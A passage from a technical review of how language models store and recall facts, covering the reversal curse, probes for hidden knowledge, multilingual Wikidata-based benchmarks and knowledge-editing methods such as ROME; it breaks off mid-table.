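Ma and Hewitt report in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that, by default, reasoning models do not use reasoning as well as they could to recall facts, and that further training can improve their recall.

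### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the difficulty with reverse questions the "reversal curse" in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave a model the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Because the celebrities were invented, the model could not have learned the reversed sentence elsewhere.

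A model that writes from left to right learns to predict the film from the director's name, but this training does not directly teach it to predict the director from the film's name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80%.

More training data does not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once with the word order reversed but names left intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed facts.

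In WikiProfile, models no longer did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they could choose from four options. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice results do not show this, because the options contain the answer. A model that sees "Love and Money" can recall that the band's bassist was Bobby Paterson and match him to the question, using only the link from band to bassist. The wrong options may also be easier to rule out. One of them here is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the other musicians' former band.

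### What it takes to know a fact

Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model filled in one blank correctly. WikiProfile requires four correct answers, including two to questions that ask for the fact in reverse. Someone who can name Bobby Paterson as the bassist of Love and Money would normally count as knowing that fact, even if his name alone would not remind them of the band.

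*Defining Knowledge* (2024) considers still stricter definitions. For example, it asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. Its survey found that philosophers and computer scientists prefer different definitions. Researchers have no agreed standard, so the share of facts that a model "knows" depends partly on the definition they choose.

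### Reading knowledge from inside the model

In an earlier study, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a definition that does not require the model to produce the answer. The model only has to score right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they formed every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

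They calculated K with scores based on the model's output probabilities and with an internal probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). If the probe gives a clearly higher K than any output-based score, they say the model has "hidden knowledge".

The study used about 1,700 questions made from Wikidata triples. The questions cover spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because such answers are hard to guess and usually unique. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers from each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added Wikidata's answer to a model's set if it was missing.

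One question is about which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. These are some of the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Right or wrong | Probability of generating it | Model's own verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
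| BMW engines | Wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The "own verdict" column gives the probability that the model calls the answer correct when prompted to check it. Only the probe scores both right answers above all the wrong ones. K depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't reflect that the probe rates every answer as more likely wrong than right, or that "Volvo" scores barely higher than "BMW Group".

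The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four properties. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50) than with the best output-based score. The increase was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Excluding questions where the model produced the right answer in other words lowers this to 7.2%.

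So far this has had little practical use. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

### Does the probe learn the facts itself?

Researchers train a probe on examples labelled right or wrong, so it could learn the task from the labels instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained a probe on random labels, which it can learn only by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, defines the resulting measure:

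selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A low value means that the probe's success may owe little to the model.

Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk in other ways. Their probe is a simple linear classifier, and they removed test questions from its 2,000 training questions, so it cannot have learned the maker of the Volvo B58 from its labels. For marriages, they also made sure that it could not learn a test answer from a training question about the same couple with the spouses reversed. Using only half of the training questions hardly changed the probe's performance.

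But the probe could have learned to recognise something other than truth. In the training data, every right answer was the model's most likely response and matched Wikidata's wording exactly. The wrong answers came from sampling with high randomness, which tends to produce odd responses. A probe could therefore do fairly well by giving higher scores to ordinary, well-formed names. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that when models generate the answers, a classifier that uses ten simple features of the visible text does as well as internal probes or better. Running such a classifier on the *Inside-Out* answers would show how much the activations add beyond the visible text.

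A probe may also detect which answers the model judges correct instead of which answers are correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined cases where the two conflict, using questions about mathematics and film actors. Probes trained to detect correct answers often ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. This probably doesn't fully explain the *Inside-Out* results, because there the probe did better than the model's own verdicts.

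Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that when a wrong answer comes from real associations with the subject, the activations look much like those for a correct answer. "BMW" for the B58 seems to be an error of this kind, although the probe happened to get that one right.

Other studies train probes to predict from a question alone whether the model will answer it correctly. Such a probe may only be detecting that the question is hard. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the average failure rate of five other models predicted a model's errors better than a probe of its own activations did. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that probes of a different model's activations often worked about as well as probes of the model's own. The model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions,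 and only where the two models disagreed. This criticism does not apply to *Inside-Out*, because its probe compares answers to the same question.

The results of *Inside-Out* are therefore suggestive but do not establish how much the models know. WikiProfile has the advantage of requiring the model to produce the answer, and it also works for models whose activations are not public.

### One store or several

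*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) argues that a model may store the same fact separately for different tasks. The "lost key" explanation assumes instead that the model stores a fact in one place and sometimes cannot recall it.

Researchers tested versions of two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They used 230 facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats use the same stored knowledge, a model that can retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it has mastered. The smaller model failed to do so in 47.9% of the cases tested, and the larger one in 50.3%.

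However, a format counted as mastered once the model could reliably retrieve just 25% of the facts in it, so some of the failures may have happened because the model was still bad at the format, not because it stored the fact elsewhere. The larger model's result also depended on how confident the model had to be in an answer, and fell to 33.5% when more confidence was required.

Facts that a model could first retrieve in an open format carried over to other formats much more often than facts it could first only recognise. Excluding true-or-false statements as the second format, the rates were 40% to 90% for the open formats and 3% to 42% for recognition. This difference makes sense because recognising an answer requires less knowledge than producing it. It is also another reason not to treat WikiProfile's multiple-choice results as proof of a stored reverse link.

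In a second experiment, a program searched for the small set of components that a model needs to recall each fact in each format, such as a country's official language in an open question. In one OLMo model, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

The search makes this outcome more likely because it selects for sets that leave everything else intact. The result shows that some parts of a fact are specific to each format, but a fact may also have a shared part that the search leaves out. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that a set might not contain the whole fact, and that their results mainly concern well-known facts.

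They also suggest that reasoning helps because it draws on what the model has stored for several formats, so it can make up for a gap in one of them. In a test on the locations of landmarks, switching off the components for one format lowered direct accuracy by between 20% and 72%, but accuracy with reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Switching off the components for a different format lowered direct accuracy by at most 8%, but accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%.

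If this is right, some of WikiProfile's recall failures have a different cause. A model that completes the passage about Love and Money but fails the direct question may have stored the bassist's name only in a form that works for completing text. WikiProfile cannot distinguish this from a failure to recall a fact stored for both formats, because it records only the model's answers. This matters for knowledge editing because changing a fact in one format could leave the old answer in another.

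## SWORD and WILA-PopQA, the same facts in several languages

A model that can recall a fact in English may fail to recall it in Korean. To test this, researchers need the same fact in both languages. Wikidata works well for this because its identifiers are the same in every language, so a program can express one triple in many languages and check whether the answers refer to the same item.

Tests of this kind go back to *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021), which put LAMA's sentences through Google Translate and took the names of entities from Wikidata and Google's knowledge base. The test covers 53 languages, but on average only 43% of the triples had names in a given language. In 32 of the 53 languages, mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, scored less than 60% of its English score on the same triples.

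The language of the sentence also affected mBERT's answers. For "X was created in ___", its most frequent answer was Japan in English, Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch. Taking the most common answer across languages raised its score from 35.0% in English to 41.1%, above the English-only BERT's 38.5%.

### True and false statements in eight languages

Most multilingual tests reward a model for finding the right answer. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, also tested whether models reject wrong ones. They sampled 500 triples from a September 2024 copy of Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. The replacement is either a random entity or a "similar" one that has the same role in another triple with the same property. Applied to Dante's birthplace, the four swaps could give these statements:

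| Replacement | Statement |
|---|---|
| None | Dante was born in Florence |
| Random subject | Mount Fuji was born in Florence |
| Similar subject | Marie Curie was born in Florence |
| Random object | Dante was born in chess |
| Similar object | Dante was born in Warsaw |

Park and colleagues checked whether the "similar" replacements were closer to the original entities than the random ones were. They ran a program that takes random walks through Wikidata's triples and gives each entity a list of numbers. Entities that turn up on the same walks get similar lists. The similar replacements were closer by this measure.

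Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote every triple as a sentence in eight languages, which produced 20,000 statements. Five models had to label each one true, false or unsure. The table shows the share of correct labels for two of the models, leaving out "unsure" answers:

| Model and language | True statements | Random subject | Similar subject | Random object | Similar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
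| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 80.8% | 70.1% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 85.4% | 45.8% | 55.7% | 51.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 88.4% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 34.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Japanese | 88.0% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 28.4% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 75.4% | 81.0% | 86.8% | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Korean | 67.2% | 78.4% | 84.8% | 85.4% | 89.2% |

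Llama accepted more of the true statements in Korean than in English, but it also accepted most of the false Korean statements, so the first result doesn't show that it knows more in Korean. On a translated version of MMLU, its German score was only about 5 points above its Korean score, compared with a gap of 26 to 28 points on the similar replacements. Meta does not list Korean or Japanese among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports.

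Park and colleagues report that the gap between European and Asian languages appears in Llama and Mistral Nemo but not in Gemini or the two Qwen3 models. They add that Qwen3's apparent stability comes from a tendency to answer "false". A simple way to allow for such tendencies is to subtract the share of false statements that a model accepts from the share of true ones. Averaging the four kinds of false statement gives:

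| Model | True accepted, English | False accepted, English | Difference, English | True accepted, Korean | False accepted, Korean | Difference, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% | 27.2% | 53.6 | 88.4% | 70.3% | 18.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.4% | 24.8% | 54.6 | 76.0% | 43.9% | 32.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.3% | 14.8% | 46.5 | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.8% | 14.5% | 57.3 | 27.4% | 5.3% | 22.1 |
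| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 16.5% | 58.9 | 67.2% | 15.6% | 51.6 |

Qwen3 14B lost almost as much in Korean as Llama did. Llama accepted too many sentences as true and Qwen3 rejected too many, but both were much worse than in English at telling true sentences from false ones. Only Gemini came close to its English result, and it had an advantage because it had written the sentences.

This difference also shrinks when a model gives nearly every statement the same label, so it does not fully remove the effect of such tendencies. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, used a measure that removes it. They scored each claim by how strongly the model preferred "true" to "false", then calculated how often a true claim scored higher than a false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across eight open models, the average was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in seven other languages. The smallest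 model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, fell from 0.857 in English to 0.523 in Arabic, but the three largest lost only 0.006 to 0.014 on average.

SWORD's other main result is that models often had more trouble rejecting nonsense than plausible falsehoods. In 59 of 80 comparisons, they did at least as well on the similar replacements as on the random ones. Park and colleagues suggest that models rely on how familiar a combination of entities is instead of checking the fact. The sentences may also contribute, because Gemini had to write a grammatical sentence even for a nonsensical triple. A reader could take "chess" in the example for the name of a town.

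### The language of the question and the language of the person

If a model does badly on Arabic questions about Arabic writers, the cause could be the language of the questions or a lack of knowledge about the writers. *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues, 2026) introduces WILA-PopQA to separate these two causes. The dataset has 231 people for each of nine languages, chosen by the languages that Wikidata lists them as having spoken, written or signed. It includes only dead people, mainly to avoid processing the personal data of living people.

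The nine groups are equally popular, as measured by the number of Wikipedia editions with an article about each person. For example, every group has 96 people with articles in 10 to 14 editions. The match is imperfect, since Li found that page views predicted models' accuracy better than the number of editions did.

Twelve open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters answered four questions about each person in all nine languages. This gives 81 combinations of question language and person's language. Iferroudjene and colleagues averaged the models' scores for each combination and calculated how much of the variation each factor explains:

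| Property | Language of the question | Language of the person | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 91.1% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Place of birth | 62.7% | 26.8% | 10.5% |
| Country of citizenship | 41.5% | 50.6% | 7.9% |
| Date of birth | 27.5% | 45.3% | 27.2% |

They conclude that the language of the question matters most overall, but it matters most for only two of the four properties, and the method may have exaggerated its effect on both. A program scored answers about occupations by how close their meaning was to Wikidata's labels, and such a program may itself give lower scores in some languages.

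For birthplaces, Italian questions scored highest for every model and every group of people. The English prompt asks for a city, but the Italian one asks for the "paese" where the person was born, which can mean either a village or a country. An answer in the right country earned 0.8 points even if the city was wrong. A model that took "paese" to mean "country" could therefore have earned most of the credit without knowing the city.

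The dates of birth are little help in judging either factor, because the models gave the exact date in only 1% of cases and the right year in fewer than 10%.

Arabic questions got the lowest scores for all four properties. Asking about people in their own language did not reliably raise scores. For people linked to Arabic, questions in English or German scored much higher than questions in Arabic. The questions were about the same people, so a lack of knowledge about them cannot explain the difference.

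### False swaps, bad translations and missing labels

Park and colleagues checked whether each swapped triple was in Wikidata and, if it was, drew another replacement. They say this guarantees a false statement, but under the open-world assumption, a triple missing from Wikidata may still be true. For example, if Wikidata gives Brooklyn as a singer's birthplace and the swap changes it to New York, the new triple is true even though Wikidata doesn't contain it.

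Similar replacements are more likely to produce statements that are true by accident, which should make statements with similar replacements look harder. The models usually did better on those statements, so accidental truths do not explain that result. They also cannot explain much of the gap between English and Korean, because both languages have the same triples. WILA-PopQA has no false statements, but a model can still lose credit for giving a true occupation that Wikidata lacks.

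Translation errors, by contrast, can affect one language more than another. For SWORD, Gemini received the Wikidata labels in each language, which makes wrong names less likely, but it could still change a sentence's meaning. Park and colleagues could check its writing only in Korean, English, French and Japanese. Native speakers translated the prompts for WILA-PopQA, but the Italian prompt shows that the question can still differ between languages.

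*PolyFact*, a set of multiple-choice questions made from Wikidata in 12 languages, gives an idea of how common such errors are. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) used one of Google's open models to write the questions, then had Claude review all 27,753 non-English questions in the test set. Claude found translation defects in 3.85% of them. Some questions treated an obscure place as a language, and others translated a proper name as if it were an ordinary word. In 784 Arabic questions across the whole dataset, "country" had become "municipality". If SWORD has a similar error rate, translation errors explain only a small part of Llama's difficulties in Korean.

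Von Rad and colleagues also found that a program could score 70% without a language model by choosing the option that was most often correct in other questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they drew new wrong options, the program's score fell to 29%. The same check would be useful for SWORD, where a model might reject a statement only because the replacement is an unusual value for the property.

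If Wikidata has no Hindi label for a town, a string comparison will reject the right answer in Hindi. Park and colleagues kept only triples with labels in all eight languages, which left 2.1 million of 788 million. Most of the remaining triples probably concern well-known entities, so the gaps between languages could be larger for the rest of Wikidata.

Iferroudjene and colleagues kept only people with at least one fully labelled value for each property. If a person's name had no label in the language of the question, they used the English name in the prompt. They converted answers about places and countries to English names and looked for matches in Wikidata. An LLM judge decided the remaining cases, and human annotators agreed with it on 91.4% of 198 sampled decisions.

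That substitution could make a question easier. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that leaving names in their original language removed 60% to 70% of the gap between languages for Google's Gemini 2.0 models. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from recognising translated names.

### Whether a fact missed in one language is known

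A single wrong answer in one language is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact there. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports no detectable difference in average accuracy between Persian and English, but up to a fifth of the questions had a right answer in one language and a wrong one in the other. Each model answered each question only once per language. If a model had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, independently in each language, the results would differ on

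2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

of the questions, even though the language made no difference. Asking the same questions twice in Persian would show how many answers change anyway.

Piratla and colleagues repeated each question ten times. Some of their questions came from ECLeKTic, a test of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. One question was when Kreeda Bharti was established, which only the Hindi Wikipedia covers. Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi. Its answers in other languages varied but centred on about the same year. Across five models, including GPT-5, combining the ten answers made the results in the two languages being compared agree for an estimated 90% to 95% of questions. Piratla and colleagues conclude that models can usually still access the fact in the second language, but with less certainty.

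The conclusion is plausible, but the estimate probably overstates how well models do in the second language. On ECLeKTic, it measures whether the average meaning of the answers is similar, and guesses spread over several decades can average out near the right year. Accuracy improved less when Piratla and colleagues added five translations of the question to the prompt. The share of cases that GPT-5 answered correctly in both the original language and another rose only from 50.9% to 54.8%.

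Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the models encode knowledge that is missing from their answers. A probe of the models' internal states separated true from false claims with a score of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. This suggests that about half of the gap between English and the other languages in the models' own answers comes from weaker encoding, and the rest from a failure to use what they have encoded.

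They then shifted and rotated each language's activations to line up with those for English, without changing the model's parameters. They used the truth labels only to choose which layers to adjust. The adjustment closed 75% of the gap on average and raised the small Llama's score in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs of claims, scores fell below their original level. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone because the improved answers come from the model itself. However, the test only requires a model to tell true claims from false ones, which is easier than producing the fact.

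Whether such a fact counts as known depends on the definition. One correct answer would be enough under Petroni and colleagues' rule, but requiring a correct answer in every language is much stricter. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 68.6% of the *PolyFact* questions correctly in English and 33.1% in Bengali, but only 5.3% in all 12 languages. Under this standard, as under WikiProfile's rule that a model must pass four questions, occasional failures add up to a very low score.

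A correct answer in only one language can also be a guess. mBERT tended to answer "Italy" when prompted in Italian, so it would often be right about Italian products even without any information about them. A correct answer is better evidence of knowledge when the language of the prompt doesn't hint at it, as when a model correctly names an Italian product's country of origin in Korean.

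## Knowledge editing, from ROME to WikiBigEdit

When an editor corrects a value in Wikidata, every query that uses the statement returns the new value. A language model has no such statement to correct, and fully retraining it on newer text is expensive. The goal of knowledge editing is to change single facts in a trained model without changing anything else. Many editing methods alter the model's parameters directly, which raises the question of where in the network a fact is stored.

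### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Like other transformers, the usual type of network for language models, it represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector in a series of layers. Each layer makes two additions:

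new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward module works on the vector of one token at a time.

Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___", which should end with "Seattle". In the first run, a program saves all the vectors. In the second, it adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run has the same noise, but the program puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The effect of that vector is the amount by which it raises the probability of the right answer:

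effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of feed-forward modules at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the output of attention modules there recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the facts to the end of the sentence.

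These are averages, and individual facts can differ. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### Rewriting one layer

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one feed-forward module to insert a new fact. One of their invented facts is that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine.

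A feed-forward module contains two matrices. The first helps to turn the incoming vector into another vector, which Meng and colleagues treat as a key. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce a value, which the layer adds to the token's vector. If k is the key for "Pierre Curie", then Wk is the information this layer adds about him. ROME changes W so that the same key produces a different value, v.

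To get k, a program averages the keys from several short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie". It then searches for a value v that makes "medicine" a likely continuation of "Pierre Curie's area of work is". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Pierre Curie is a", which helps to protect its other knowledge about him. The new matrix is:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

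- W and W′ are the matrix before and after the edit.
- k is the key for the subject, and v is the new value.
- C summarises which keys usually occur. It is the product KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.
- Λ is a column that points from the old value to the new one.

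The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying W′ by k shows that the edit works:

W′k = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = Wk + (v − Wk) = v

The same formula shows how an edit can affect other subjects. If another subject has the key x, its value changes by

W′x − Wx = s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

If s is 0.1, the other subject's value moves a tenth as much as Curie's. Including C minimizes the total disturbance to existing keys, but the value for a subject with a key similar to Curie's can still change.

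### Three measures of an edit

After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change the model's answer for another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it had wrongly placed in astronomy. When MEND, a method that trains a second network to calculate the changes, made the same edit, the model also placed Millikan in medicine.

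Researchers usually judge edits by three measures, though the names vary. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model states the new fact when given the original prompt. Generality is the share of reworded prompts that also produce it. Locality is the share of unrelated facts for which the model's answer stays the same. *ROSE* (2026), which edits models that process both images and text, still uses all three.

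Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a test with 21,919 invented facts whose subjects, properties and objects all exist in Wikidata. A program makes each false fact by replacing the true object with one from another fact with the same property. It then queries Wikidata for neighbours, which are other entities with the original property and object. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to another city, the neighbours might include the Louvre, which should stay in Paris. Gaps in Wikidata matter little here because the test needs only ten true neighbours, not a complete list.

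These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 facts:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three measures. But CounterFact's standard is low, because it counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, even if the model would actually answer with something else. This is also why the unedited model scores 22.2% on made-up facts.

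### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where models store facts. On average, edits generalised best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the best layer to edit should also differ between the two facts.

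They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and similar methods usually edit. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at several layers and measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new object. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

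ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much more variation remained unexplained, but tracing accounted for at most 3.2 percentage points of it. The result also held for reworded prompts and for neighbours.

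Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same vector, so a large addition in one layer can outweigh several smaller ones in others. In their view, tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model processes a sentence, but not where a change will alter the answer.

A successful edit at layer 6 is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored there. If a model can state a fact without documents, it is still reasonable to say that the fact is stored somewhere in its parameters. But neither tracing nor editing has established that a typical fact has a single location, and Elhelo and colleagues' experiments with different question formats suggest that at least parts of a fact may not have one.

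### The consequences of an edit

If Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, the league he plays in changes, and probably his country of residence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits to test whether editing one fact in a model also updates related facts like these. It contains 2,000 facts recently added to or changed in Wikidata, 1,000 invented facts about random subjects and 1,000 invented facts about popular ones.

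One example gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. RippleEdits uses Wikidata to generate six kinds of questions about an edit like this:

| What the question tests | Example | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Link to a fact about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
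| Link from another subject | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Another name for the subject | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Other values of the same property | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Other properties of the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Wikidata supplies the aliases and the linked facts, and Cohen and colleagues wrote the logical rules by hand for 54 properties. Some of the rules have exceptions. For example, one rule is that siblings have the same mother, which is false for many half-siblings. Some consequences of invented facts also can't be determined. If Pierre Curie had been a doctor, nobody can say whether he would still have worked with Marie Curie.

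Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. With GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each of the two kinds of linked facts. It also scored only 37.6% on other properties of the subject, so the edited model usually failed questions about the subject that it had answered correctly before. CounterFact does not measure this damage because its neighbours are different subjects. Accuracy was high only for other names of the subject, at 86.8% or more in every experiment.

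A much simpler method did better. It leaves the parameters unchanged and begins the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the invented facts about random subjects, LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, scored an average of 82.5% with this method and 48.7% with ROME. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of LLaMA's errors with each method. The model had abstained in 71% of cases with the prompt and 45% with ROME, and had given a wrong or unrelated answer in 18% with the prompt and 34.5% with ROME.

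Changing one statement in Wikidata updates the results of every query that depends on it. A model edited with ROME often states the new fact but answers related questions as if nothing had changed, or gets them wrong in a new way. The model therefore stores the edited fact in a weaker sense than a knowledge base stores a triple. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME treats "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse as separate facts, so changing both takes two edits.

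Later tests found the same weakness on a larger scale. UniEdit, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, built from Wikidata, has 311,000 entries in 25 domains, from biology to literature. Its generality questions combine rewordings, aliases, reversed facts and chains of several facts. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
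| No edit | 43.7% | 51.8% | 100.0% |
| ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% | 95.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 51.9% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 93.5% | 89.5% | 80.8% |

The unedited model did fairly well because most of UniEdit's facts are presumably true, unlike CounterFact's. GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, and ROME both made the model state almost every new fact but had almost no effect on the harder questions. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical consequences as the hardest category in this kind of test, and *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) also reports that edited models do much worse on the facts that follow from an edit than on the edited facts themselves.

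### From Wikidata snapshots to 506,035 questions

Keeping a model up to date takes many edits, one after another. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit to test repeated editing with real changes to Wikidata. They compared successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024. This produced 506,035 questions across eight periods, with between 26,790 and 121,754 in each.

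For each period, a program sorts triples into those that are unchanged between the two snapshots and those that are new or changed. It removes triples with very long names or non-Roman characters, and those whose subject has several values for the property. GPT-3.5 turns the remaining changes into questions. A newer model rewords the questions and also writes versions in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective.

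The program tests locality by pairing each change with a similar triple that has a different object. It also combines changes that share an entity into two-step questions. For example, Wikidata lists the iPod as the origin of the name "podcast" and Apple as the iPod's manufacturer, which together give the question "Who manufactures the product that podcasts are named after?" Only about 3.9% of the changes can be combined this way.

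The five open models in the study, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, failed about 82% of the questions before any editing. They did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on older ones.

### New events, corrections and vandalism

A difference between two snapshots shows that Wikidata has changed, but not that the world has. One question in WikiBigEdit is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, a Persian scholar who died about 900 years ago. Nothing about that can have happened in 2024, so an editor must have added or altered the entry. There are several possible reasons for a change, and each calls for a different response from someone who maintains a model:

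| Reason for the change | The model's earlier answer | Suitable edit |
|---|---|---|
| New event | May have been right when training ended | Add the new value and keep the old one with its dates |
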